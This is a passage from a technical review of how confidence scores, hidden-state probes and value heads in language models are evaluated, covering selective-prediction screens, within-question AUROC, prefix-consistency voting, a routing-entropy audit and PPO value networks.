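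Cacioli added the requirement for passing after testing the screen on simulated models that have no information about the answer. One of them kept 80% of its answers at random, and an earlier version of the screen passed it about half the time. The current version passes it 2% to 3% of the time.

Of 20 real models, 15 passed, though the correlation between keeping an answer and being right was weak, at 0.10 to 0.32. DeepSeek-R1 failed because it withdrew 95% of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and a Qwen reasoning model kept 26 of 27, but they made too few errors for a firm verdict. A model that keeps every wrong answer must make at least 35 errors before the screen can fail it, and half of the 20 models made fewer. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano withdrew some answers, but with no detectable relation to whether those answers were right. When Cacioli repeated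 the screen on random halves of the questions, only six models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

The screen needs a cutoff before it can use stated percentages, and the choice of cutoff largely determines whether a model passes. With a cutoff of 50, 24 of 33 models failed because almost all their answers were above it. With a cutoff between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 passed. Gemma 3 1B, which said exactly 100 for 96% of the questions, didn't pass at any cutoff, and its AUROC was 0.498. But passing is a low bar, since Gemma 3 12B passed at a cutoff of 95 with an AUROC of 0.505.

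Across the 20 models, the AUROC of the stated percentages had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how well the decisions to keep or withdraw answers tracked correctness. DeepSeek-R1's percentages, for example, had an AUROC of 0.769 even though its decisions were useless as a filter.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, published in November 2026, which withdraws the most striking results of the first. Version 1 had reported a correlation of −0.80 between DeepSeek-R1's confidence and its correctness, and an accuracy of only 11% among its most confident tenth of answers. But R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions, and the software recorded these refusals as confident answers, which the grader marked wrong. Without the refusals, R1's accuracy stays near 98% at every coverage. The grader, which compared strings of text, had also marked many correct answers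 wrong. Of the 168 errors it counted in the free-text questions, 83 were correct answers according to one regrade and 73 according to a stricter one.

Cacioli also withdrew the claim that the screen predicts how well selective prediction will work, because both measures came largely from the same decisions on the same questions, which made the evidence nearly circular. Cacioli withdrew a reanalysis of another team's data as well, because nobody could reproduce it from the data that team had released. The corrected rules still need a test on new data, because Cacioli finalized them using the same answers they now classify.

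A shuffled baseline would not have caught the error about R1, because shuffling tests whether the recorded confidence is associated with the recorded correctness, and in the faulty records it was. A permutation test would have given a tiny p-value even though the software had created the pattern.

### Confidence and difficulty

A confidence score that beats a random sample may only be separating easy questions from hard ones. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of maths problems by the share of other language models that got them wrong, then correlated this with signals from a single model. Two of these signals measure how much the model's answers vary, one when the researchers reword the problem and the other when they sample several responses.

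| Signal | Correlation, E2H-AMC | Correlation, HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Average token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 |

Solution length in tokens tracked difficulty about as well as the best confidence signals and much better than token entropy. Among problems the model had solved, length had the highest average correlation with difficulty, at 0.535. So a signal can reflect how hard a problem is for other models without indicating whether this particular answer contains errors.

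Length is therefore a sensible baseline for confidence, and measuring it takes almost no computation. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a predictor that used response length, the number of hesitations, token probabilities and the model's stated confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.858 with Qwen3-14B, against 0.825 for stated confidence alone and 0.636 for answer probability. The gain from the extra features didn't transfer to three other sets of questions, where the same predictor averaged 0.697 and stated confidence averaged 0.715.

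Confidence can still carry information beyond the difficulty of a case. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* tests this with judgements of contrast and shape, where stimulus strength directly measures how hard each case is.

| Predictor | AUROC, contrast | AUROC, shape |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the stimulus | 0.952 | 0.908 |
| Confidence | 0.958 | 0.815 |
| Both | 0.970 | 0.922 |

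*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that confidence predicts correctness among cases of similar difficulty. For shapes, confidence has an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.5 for chance. But difficulty alone has a much higher AUROC, and adding confidence raises it by only 0.014.

Someone who just wants fewer errors may not care whether a score works by detecting hard questions. But this matters a great deal when choosing between answers to the same question, because the question's difficulty is the same for every answer.

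### Choosing between answers to one question

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times and the hard one right once. Every answer to the easy question receives a confidence score of 1, and every answer to the hard one receives 0.

The ten right and ten wrong answers make 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 81 pairs, the right answer comes from the easy question and the wrong one from the hard question, so the right answer scores higher. In another 18 pairs, both answers come from the same question and tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each question, however, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

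This score works very well for selective prediction. Keeping the more confident half of the answers raises accuracy from 50% to 90%. But the score can't help choose between answers to the same question, because all ten have the same score. Picking the "most confident" one is the same as picking at random, and is right half the time on average.

The within-question AUROC measures this second ability directly. Researchers calculate an AUROC for each question that has both right and wrong answers, then average the results. They leave out the other questions because it makes no difference which answer is chosen there. The matching shuffled baseline reassigns scores only among answers to the same question. In the example, every such shuffle leaves the overall AUROC at 0.90, so none of that 0.90 came from telling right answers from wrong ones within a question.

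Taubenfeld and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind in 2025 to explain why the best-calibrated confidence score was the least useful for voting. They had sampled several responses to each question and given more confident responses more weight in the vote. The table shows averages over nine models and four datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after rescaling, and the last column is the reduction in the number of responses needed to match an unweighted vote.

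| Score | Calibration error | Within-question ranking | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Answer probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

Savings are larger for confidence scores that more often rank a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question, where chance is 50%. Savings show no such relation to calibration. Even the best score in the table ranks the wrong answer first in more than a third of pairs.

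Zhou and colleagues tested four certainty scores on five newer reasoning models, using competition maths and graduate-level science questions. In all 20 combinations, the score was better at ranking questions than at ranking answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at ranking answers to the same question. Certainty early in a response already reflected the question's difficulty, while the weaker information about whether the answer was right was concentrated near the end. The researchers therefore used early certainty to decide how many responses to generate and late certainty to weight the votes. This method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for an unweighted vote over 256 responses, and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

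Voting accuracy can't replace the within-question AUROC as a test of the score. Suppose four responses give the same wrong answer with a confidence of 1, and a fifth gives the right answer with a confidence of 2. The score ranks the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2.

### Prefix consistency and majority vote

A random answer is the right baseline for testing whether a score carries any information within a question, but it is easy to beat. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among the samples, does much better without a confidence score. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, report the accuracy of both methods for three models on four maths and science benchmarks. On average, a random answer is right 52% of the time and the majority answer 67%.

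Their own signal, prefix consistency, measures whether a model reaches the same answer when it redoes the last part of its reasoning. They cut the written reasoning after three-quarters of its tokens and have the model write the rest again. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad science problems, the model repeated its answer 66% of the time when the answer was right and 22% of the time when it was wrong. In the strongest weighting they tried, a repeated answer gets eight times the weight of one that appears only once.

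Such a weighted vote can pick the right answer even when most of the samples are wrong. With two possible answers, majority voting needs the model to be right more than half the time. Let r_C be the rate at which right answers come back and r_W the rate for wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the weighted vote only needs the model to be right more than r_W/(r_C + r_W) of the time. If r_C is 66% and r_W is 22%, that threshold is about 25%.

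They compared prefix consistency with other scores by within-question AUROC, averaged over the four benchmarks. Ministral3-14B has its own column here because it behaved so differently from the other four models.

| Score | Four other models | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix consistency | 0.680 | 0.720 |
| DeepConf, last tokens | 0.612 | 0.383 |
| P(True) | 0.592 | 0.460 |
| Self-certainty | 0.553 | 0.357 |
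| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.537 | 0.501 |

Prefix consistency came first in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. DeepConf was moderately useful on most models, but on Ministral it was below 0.5 on every benchmark, so Ministral's wrong answers tended to have higher scores than its correct ones. P(True) did best on Nemotron2-9B, where it reached 0.724 on one maths contest, and was only slightly better than chance on many of the others.

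The voting results mostly followed the same pattern. Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needed to get three-quarters of the way from a random answer's accuracy to the best accuracy majority voting could achieve. With Ministral on the AIME 2025 maths contest, weighting votes by DeepConf took 1.2 times as many tokens as unweighted majority voting, and weighting by P(True) took 1.9 times as many. Prefix consistency took about a quarter as many, including the text it had to regenerate. But with GPT-OSS-120B on a different contest, where DeepConf had a within-question AUROC of 0.73, it needed 28% fewer tokens than majority voting to get nine-tenths of the way, and prefix consistency needed 54% fewer.

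A model would often repeat an answer that many samples share even if it started again from the beginning, so part of the AUROC for prefix consistency could reflect how common the answer is. The main AUROC comparison doesn't include answer frequency as a baseline. The voting results address this problem, because majority voting already uses frequency and prefix consistency usually improves on it. Prefix consistency helps little when a random answer is almost always right. On AIME 2025, Nemotron3-30B's random answers were right 90% of the time, and majority voting used less compute than prefix consistency.

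### A probe as a selector

Xi and colleagues tested whether a probe can choose answers better than a vote. They trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer will be correct, using the activations after the model finishes reasoning and just before it writes its final answer. They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and picked the one with the highest probe score. The last column shows how often at least one of the 32 was right, which is the highest accuracy any selector could achieve.

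| Model and questions | Random answer | Probe's choice | Majority vote | Any of 32 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 72.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 44.0% | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 6.6% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.4% | 71.7% | 72.8% | 84.4% |
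| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 20.7% | 23.1% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 37.0% | 40.6% | 40.5% | 63.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 6.1% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 26.2% |

The probe beats a random answer in every row, by about three points on average. Majority voting does slightly better than the probe on average without access to activations, and both methods score far below the last column. A paper that reported only the comparison with random answers could reasonably call the probe a successful selector.

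On TriviaQA with Qwen, the probe's overall AUROC was 0.948, but its within-question AUROC was 0.743. Across all four question sets, the within-question figure was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Scoring each answer by how often it appeared among the samples gave 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral. Selection could help on only 266 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions with Qwen, because the ten samples for each of the others were all right or all wrong.

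Xi and colleagues therefore used the probe to teach models to state their confidence more accurately. They replaced the percentages in a model's own responses with the probe's scores and trained a model on the edited text. For Qwen, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on the three sets of questions not used in training fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. In another version, they labeled every answer to a question with the average of the probe's scores for that question. Averaging removes the probe's information about which answer is right, yet the gap fell further, to 0.099, and AUROC was 0.785, so the useful part of the signal was about the question rather than the individual answer.

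Neither the probe nor the retrained model could detect consistent mistakes. Xi and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model chose the same wrong answer every time. Every measure of confidence stayed high on these, between 0.65 and 0.89. Majority voting can't correct such mistakes either, because the samples give the same wrong answer.

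## Hidden states against the model's own output confidence

Output confidence is available without training a probe, so a probe for errors is worth training only if it can separate right from wrong answers that have the same confidence. This means testing whether P(T = 1 | c, R) differs from P(T = 1 | c), where T indicates whether the answer is correct, c is the confidence, and R is the internal signal.

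Suppose a model gives many answers with a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of them are right. If 90% are right in the half where a signal is high and 70% are right in the half where it is low, the signal adds information beyond the confidence score. A signal that only repeats the confidence score would be the same for every answer at 0.8, so it would add nothing, even though it could have an excellent AUROC over all answers.

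### What the measured gain consists of

The information that the signal R adds about T beyond the confidence c is I(T; R | c) = H(T | c) − H(T | c, R). The first term is the lowest possible log-loss for a predictor of T that uses only confidence, and the second is the lowest possible for one that also uses the signal.

Researchers only have fitted predictors, which do worse than the best possible ones because data are limited or because the predictor can't take the right shape. Let f_c be the fitted predictor that sees only confidence and e_c its excess loss, the amount by which its loss L(f_c) is above H(T | c). Let f_cR and e_cR be the same for the predictor that also sees the signal. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the equation that Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, use to interpret their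 results:

L(f_c) − L(f_cR) = I(T; R | c) + e_c − e_cR

In the example, H(T | c) is 0.500 nats and H(T | c, R) is 0.468, so the signal adds 0.032 nats. Suppose the confidence-only predictor is simple and has an excess loss of only 0.005, while the other predictor has to find the signal among thousands of activations and overfits, with an excess loss of 0.040. The measured losses are then 0.505 and 0.508, a gain of −0.003. The probe seems slightly harmful even though the signal separates answers that are right 90% of the time from answers that are right 70% of the time. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent.

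A confidence-only predictor that fits poorly can also create a false gain. In the earlier example of adding O² to a regression on O, the whole gain came from the excess loss of the first regression. Researchers therefore need a confidence-only predictor that fits well before they can trust a positive gain, and they need to know how much of a real effect the combined predictor would have detected before they can trust a null result.

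The information term also has a ceiling, because a signal can't remove more uncertainty than the model's output confidence leaves. The ceiling is 0.50 nats for answers that are right 80% of the time and 0.056 nats for answers that are right 99% of the time.

Confidence is only one number from the model's output, and conditioning on the complete output isn't always a stricter test than conditioning on confidence. Suppose that among answers with confidence 0.8, the signal and another feature of the output are each high or low at random, independently of each other. Answers are right 90% of the time when the two match and 70% when they don't. The signal alone leaves the best estimate at 80%, so it adds nothing to confidence, but it adds 0.032 nats once the other feature is also known. The opposite can also happen, since a signal calculated from the output can add to confidence but never to the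 complete output.

### The routing-entropy audit

In an Attention-Residual network, each layer starts from a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs rather than their plain sum, and the weights depend on the input. The entropy of these weights, or routing entropy, measures how evenly a layer draws on the earlier ones. Nothing in the training makes routing entropy track errors, so a high value may mean only that an even mix is useful, not that the answer is likely to be wrong.

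Liang and colleagues tested this idea on 24 image classifiers, with three random seeds for each combination of two architectures (Swin-Tiny and DeiT-Small), two image datasets and two forms of Attention-Residual design. The classifiers' accuracy on their 10,000 test images ranged from 68% to 92%.

The researchers sorted each model's test images into 15 bins by confidence. Within each bin, they compared accuracy on the third of images with the lowest average routing entropy and the third with the highest, and they used the largest gap in any bin as their statistic. For the null distribution, they shuffled the entropy values within bins 5,000 times, which preserved the relation between entropy and confidence. They also tested six models of a third architecture, each trained once, for a total of 30 tests.

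Two of the 30 p-values were below 0.05. One Swin-Tiny model had a gap of 35 percentage points in one bin, with p = 0.038, though its weighted average gap over all bins was only 1.6 points. One DeiT-Small model had p = 0.049. 30 tests would produce 1.5 such results on average by chance, and neither p-value was close to the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017.

The second check was replication. Swin-Tiny models trained from two other seeds gave p-values of 0.477 and 0.699, and DeiT-Small models gave 0.927 and 0.747. A researcher who had trained only the first Swin-Tiny model could have published a significant result.

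For the third check, the researchers trained small probes to predict whether each classification was right. The first probe received the model's confidence and the full entropy profile, which has between 8 and 23 numbers, one for each layer that has a choice of earlier results. The other two also received the confidence, but one had zeros in place of the profile and the other had the profile of a different, randomly chosen image. The table gives the first probe's log-loss minus that of each of the other two, in thousandths of a nat, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative number means the probe with the real profile predicted better.

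| Models | Against shuffled profiles | Against confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | −0.45 | +1.24 |
| Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | −0.16 | +0.66 |
| DeiT-Small, CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | +2.83 |
| DeiT-Small, CIFAR-100 | −0.16 | +0.39 |
| All 24 | −0.30 [−0.54, −0.10] | +1.28 [+0.45, +2.36] |

The real profile did better than a shuffled one in every row, but worse than no profile. The ranking was the same by Brier score. The intervals are rough because there were only four combinations of architecture and dataset. Still, a researcher who had used only the shuffled baseline would have concluded that routing entropy predicts errors.

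Shuffling whole profiles across all images is the wrong null for this question because it destroys the correlation between routing entropy and confidence along with any relation to correctness. The probe must learn to ignore a shuffled profile as noise, while the real profile at least agrees with the confidence score. In the table, the shuffled profile raised the loss by 1.58 thousandths of a nat over confidence alone and the real one by 1.28, so the real profile did better only in that it raised the loss less. A suitable shuffle would exchange profiles only between images of nearly equal confidence, as the first check did.

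Small procedural choices changed the result by more than the size of the effect. An earlier version of the profile probe scaled its inputs using all the data, including the test images, and shuffled profiles across the training and test sets. It also used accuracy instead of log-loss to decide when to stop training. On 23 of the models, that version seemed to lower the loss by 19.9 thousandths of a nat compared with confidence alone, although the interval included zero. With the corrected procedure, the loss on the same models increased by 1.3 thousandths of a nat.

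To find out how informative these null results are, Liang and colleagues tested the probes on data with a known effect. They kept a model's real confidence scores and profiles but replaced the labels with simulated ones that depended on the profile by a set amount. At the largest setting, the profile added 0.010 nats over confidence alone. This is not a negligible difference, since for answers at a confidence of 0.8 it corresponds to one half being right about 86% of the time and the other about 74%.

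The profile probe recovered 59% and 52% of this gain in the two Swin-Tiny settings, and 33% and 24% in the two DeiT-Small settings. When the injected effect was 0.005 nats, recovery ranged from −11% to 32%, so in one setting the probe did worse than confidence alone even though the profile contained real information. The shuffling test from the first check was no more reliable. At the Bonferroni threshold, it detected the 0.010-nat effect in 85% of simulated datasets in one setting and 18.5% in another.

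A simpler probe, whose only extra input was the variation in entropy between layers, shows how adding an input can increase loss. In simulations with no routing effect, its loss was 3.4 to 5.2 thousandths of a nat higher than that of the same method with confidence alone. An increase of that size would have hidden a real effect of 2 thousandths, as it did in the simulations.

When the researchers conditioned on the classifier's complete output, the result was unclear. The profile raised the loss by 0.87 thousandths of a nat, with an interval from −0.05 to 2.46. On CIFAR-100, the selection procedure always chose a simple regression on the output over the neural network, so the measured difference was exactly zero. The researchers then designed a probe that keeps the simple regression fixed and learns only a correction from the profile. In simulations, it recovered 8% and 23% of the 0.010 effect.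 They had decided beforehand to use the probe on real labels only if it averaged at least 25%, so they did not use it.

Routing entropy therefore has no demonstrated value as a warning sign in these models, but the audit can't rule out a modest effect. It covers small image classifiers, all trained with an extra penalty for poor calibration, so the result may not carry over to language models.

### Language-model probes with strong baselines

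No study of language-model probes covered here includes an injected effect, but several compare a probe with a good measure of output confidence. *Confidence Without Cause*, the study of shortcuts in physics problems, compares its probe with eight predictors that don't use activations. One problem asks for an object's kinetic energy, giving its mass and speed but also the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly whatever the floor area is, but the log-probability it gives to the correct answer falls by 1.03 nats when the area changes from 10 to 80 square metres. Before the model answers, the probe predicts which of 135 groups of problems show a drop of at least 0.5 nats, so its label is sensitivity to irrelevant details rather than correctness.

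| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A language model acting as judge | 0.480 |
| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Classifier on the words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the model's token entropy | 0.727 |
| Probe | 0.760 |
| Probe trained to predict correctness instead | 0.766 |

The probe's 95% interval runs from 0.675 to 0.838. To compare it with entropy, the researchers resampled the groups of problems 10,000 times and scored both predictors on the same sample each time. This paired comparison is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because a hard sample usually lowers both scores. The probe scored higher in 72% of the samples, so its lead of 0.033 could easily be due to chance. The probe's score comes from the best of 28 layers, with no correction for that choice, so its real lead may be smaller.

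The results also include a likely case of excess loss. A predictor that combined nine measurements, including entropy and prompt length, had an AUROC of 0.705, below the 0.727 from entropy alone. Adding activations raised the combined predictor's AUROC by 0.067 (interval −0.001 to 0.137), which put it only 0.045 above entropy alone.

Which predictor is better depends on the use. The probe had a slightly better Brier score than entropy (0.204 against 0.214), but at a false-alarm rate of 10% it missed 71% of the sensitive groups, while entropy missed 64%. It is also unclear whether the probe works on new kinds of physics. When the researchers held out a whole area, such as thermodynamics, the AUROC was still 0.750, but a shuffled-label test gave p = 0.368.

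*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden-state probes with the model's output confidence on code. Most of the models tested are diffusion language models, which start from masked text and revise many positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The paper compares only passing and failing attempts at the same problem, as judged by that problem's tests, so neither the probe nor the confidence score could succeed by recognising easy problems.

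On DiffuCoder, the within-problem AUROC was 0.842 for the probe and 0.838 for token entropy. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, it was 0.677 for the probe and 0.703 for the log-probability of the program. The researchers advise against using their own intervals, because their resampling method counted a problem only once even when it was drawn several times. They also chose the probe's best layer using the same scores they report, which gave it an advantage over the confidence measures. The probe's lead of 0.004 on DiffuCoder means very little, because that comparison rests on 95 attempts at 19 problems.

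Coding style can't fully explain the probe's performance on DiffuCoder. The probe could also distinguish working programs from broken ones when the researchers had made only a small edit, such as changing "<" to "<=", with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. But the information seems to be about as easy to get from the model's output. Pushing DiffuCoder's activations along the probe's direction also didn't help it write better code. It solved 14 of 30 tasks that way, compared with 15 with no intervention and 15 with random directions.

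*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* shows a clearer advantage for hidden states, but against a different kind of baseline. Its probe uses the activations of Qwen3 models as they reason through hard maths problems to predict whether the final answer is right. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 on both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, had an AUROC of 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model.

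For both models, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero but was entirely below 0.05, the smallest lead the researchers had decided in advance to count as evidence that the probe uses information in the activations. A plain logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse than their more flexible classifier, so using it as the baseline would have made the probe look better. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC, which suggests that the activations contain something these features miss. None of the features is an output probability, so the result doesn't show whether the model's own confidence would have provided the same information.

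### More information, but not about correctness

Activations can contain much information that output confidence lacks and still be no better at predicting errors. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. They also trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before the answer.

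These activations predicted the model's later verbal confidence much better than its output probabilities did. They explained 27% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what output confidence explained. However, the probe had a lower AUROC for predicting correctness than output confidence did (0.59 against 0.62).

The researchers then tested whether hidden information about the model's own errors affects when it abstains. They took the part of the probe's correctness signal that neither output confidence nor stated confidence could account for, and used it to predict abstention. The AUROC was 0.51, which is close to chance. This result concerns only the leftover correctness signal, since changing the activations themselves had a large effect on abstention. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when the researchers pushed its activations toward low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed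 them toward high confidence.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for output confidence, even though it was worse at predicting which answers were right. A signal can therefore influence what a model does without accurately measuring its errors. But a correctness AUROC of 0.62 is low, so neither the output nor the activations predict correctness well on these questions, and the leftover signal had little chance to be useful.

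Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found something similar at the line break just after the answer. Activations there explain much of the variation in the model's stated confidence that the token probabilities don't explain. Copying these activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the model's stated confidence in the second, although its question and answer stayed the same. The researchers interpret the activations as a richer evaluation of the answer than the token probabilities provide. Because these results concern stated confidence rather than correctness, they don't show that the richer evaluation is more accurate.

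The gap between containing information and predicting errors is widest in Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. The researchers gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an early step. A linear probe separated corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. The best measure of output uncertainty, such as token entropy or log-probability, had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model.

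In that comparison, the activations detected the planted error far better than output uncertainty did. But the same probe could not predict whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer on a problem the model otherwise solved (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The researchers had trained it to detect the planted error, so a probe trained on final answers might have done better. Output uncertainty is also a weak baseline for detecting the planted error, since anyone can find the error in the text by redoing the arithmetic.

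### How many confident answers are wrong

Probes can add the most where a model is confident and wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this case in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They asked 15 models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, whether claims from five datasets were true. For each model and dataset, they kept the half of the claims on which the probability of "Yes" was furthest from 50%. On these claims, they compared how well that probability and a probe separated true claims from false ones.

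The comparison uses two kinds of linear probe, a logistic regression and a mass-mean probe. The mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average activations of false claims to the average of true ones. For each probe, the table gives the median over models of the probe's AUROC minus the AUROC of the model's own confidence.

| Dataset | Confident answers that were wrong | Lead, mass-mean | Lead, logistic |
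|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Geometry of Truth (simple facts) | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

On TruthfulQA, both probes beat the output confidence for all 15 models. Gorbett and colleagues explain this by the share of confident errors. If nearly all of a model's confidence values are close to 0% or 100%, they only divide the claims into two groups. When errors are equally common among true and false claims, the AUROC is about one minus the error rate, or 0.61 if 39% of the answers are wrong and 0.88 if 12% are. A perfect probe could lead by 0.39 in the first case but only 0.12 in the second.

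This explains the TruthfulQA result, but not the order of the other datasets. RTE has the second-highest share of confident errors but the smallest lead for the logistic probe, while Geometry of Truth has the lowest share but a larger lead than RTE, IMDB or BoolQ. Part of this could be noise, since RTE has only 277 claims. A better explanation is that the share of confident errors differs greatly between models, which a single figure per dataset doesn't show. On Geometry of Truth, the logistic probe's lead was 0.54 for GPT-J, an older model, and 0.00 for Llama-70B. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so GPT-J's own confidence scored at most 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

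On Llama-405B, the largest model, no probe led the model's output confidence by more than 0.06 on any dataset, so the output already provided nearly everything the probes could find. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-70B, the logistic probe led by 0.00 on film reviews and 0.12 on TruthfulQA. On the base version, it led by 0.39 and 0.30. The two versions have the same architecture and size, but the base version is probably much worse at turning what it represents into a "Yes" or "No" answer.

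A large lead can therefore mean that the activations contain something the model can't express, or that the researchers asked in a way that got a poor answer. Gorbett and colleagues used no chat formatting and turned off reasoning in the six models that offer it. Under these conditions, the lead was above 0.3 on several datasets for some recent models, and it might be smaller if the models answered in their normal format. The comparison does apply to someone who has only a quick yes/no probability, and for them a probe is often worth having.

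A probe could help when a model is confidently wrong, but it may make the same errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* sorts wrong answers by cause, which the researchers identified by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning. In some wrong answers, one step ruined an attempt that could have succeeded until then. For the 8B model, the probe gave 81% of these answers at least a 50% chance of being right. In others, the model could still have reached the right answer from every point the researchers tested, and the probe gave 47% of these at least a 50% chance.

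These blind spots depend partly on how the researchers train the probe. Given one answer from each of these two groups, the first probe scored the one with the ruined attempt higher 76% of the time. A second probe read the same activations but, for wrong answers, was trained on the share of restarts that succeeded from each point. It scored the ruined attempt higher only 40% of the time.

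## Value heads and critics against random choice

A value head estimates how often a model would succeed if it continued from a given point. An early one for language models scored whole questions instead of steps. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled answers to each training question, checked which were right, and trained a head to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The head did well on similar questions and partly generalised to other tasks, though its probabilities were poorly calibrated there. It could help someone decide when to trust the model, but it can't rank several answers to the same question because its score doesn't depend on the answer.

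Value heads for reinforcement learning and search must compare different continuations of the same answer, so the natural baseline is to choose one at random.

### What a value head learns

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. In maths, the score, called the reward, is usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward comes only at the end, so the algorithm has to determine which steps deserve credit.

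Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm, uses a value network for this. The network usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. It reads the problem and the solution so far, sₜ, and estimates the average reward the current model would get by finishing from there. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the chance of a right answer. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, give the training loss as the average over tokens of

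½ × (V̂(sₜ) − G)²

where V̂(sₜ) is the network's estimate and G is the reward the solution eventually received. Every token of a right solution has a target of 1, and every token of a wrong one has a target of 0. The best possible estimate is therefore the share of solutions passing through sₜ that end up right.

In its simplest form, PPO credits each token with the change in value it causes, called the advantage:

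advantage = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

If a step raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, its advantage is 0.3 and PPO makes the step more likely, but the step gets no credit if the value network's estimate stays the same.

GRPO is simpler than PPO and has no value network. It samples several answers to the same problem, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in an answer the same credit. GRPO often works well, which is surprising if PPO's value network provides useful information about individual steps.

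### Ranking five possible next steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the value network of DeepSeekMath 7B during PPO training on MATH, a set of competition problems. They estimated the true value of a reasoning step by having the model finish the solution from that step 256 times and taking the share of correct answers. The standard error of this share is at most √(0.25/256), or about 3 percentage points.

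They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest true value. If one step is best, a random choice is right 20% of the time. The network's accuracy stayed near chance for most of training and improved only slightly.

This network was well trained by the usual measure, with estimates that explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A network that outputs 0.95 at every step of an easy problem and 0.05 at every step of a hard one explains 81% of the variance, but it gives all five alternative steps the same value. Confidence scores can also reflect how hard a problem is without distinguishing between alternative steps.

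The ranking test is difficult because most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success. The five alternatives often have nearly equal true values, so sampling noise can decide which one counts as best. Value estimates made by sampling a few new continuations from each step (nine by default) still identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training.

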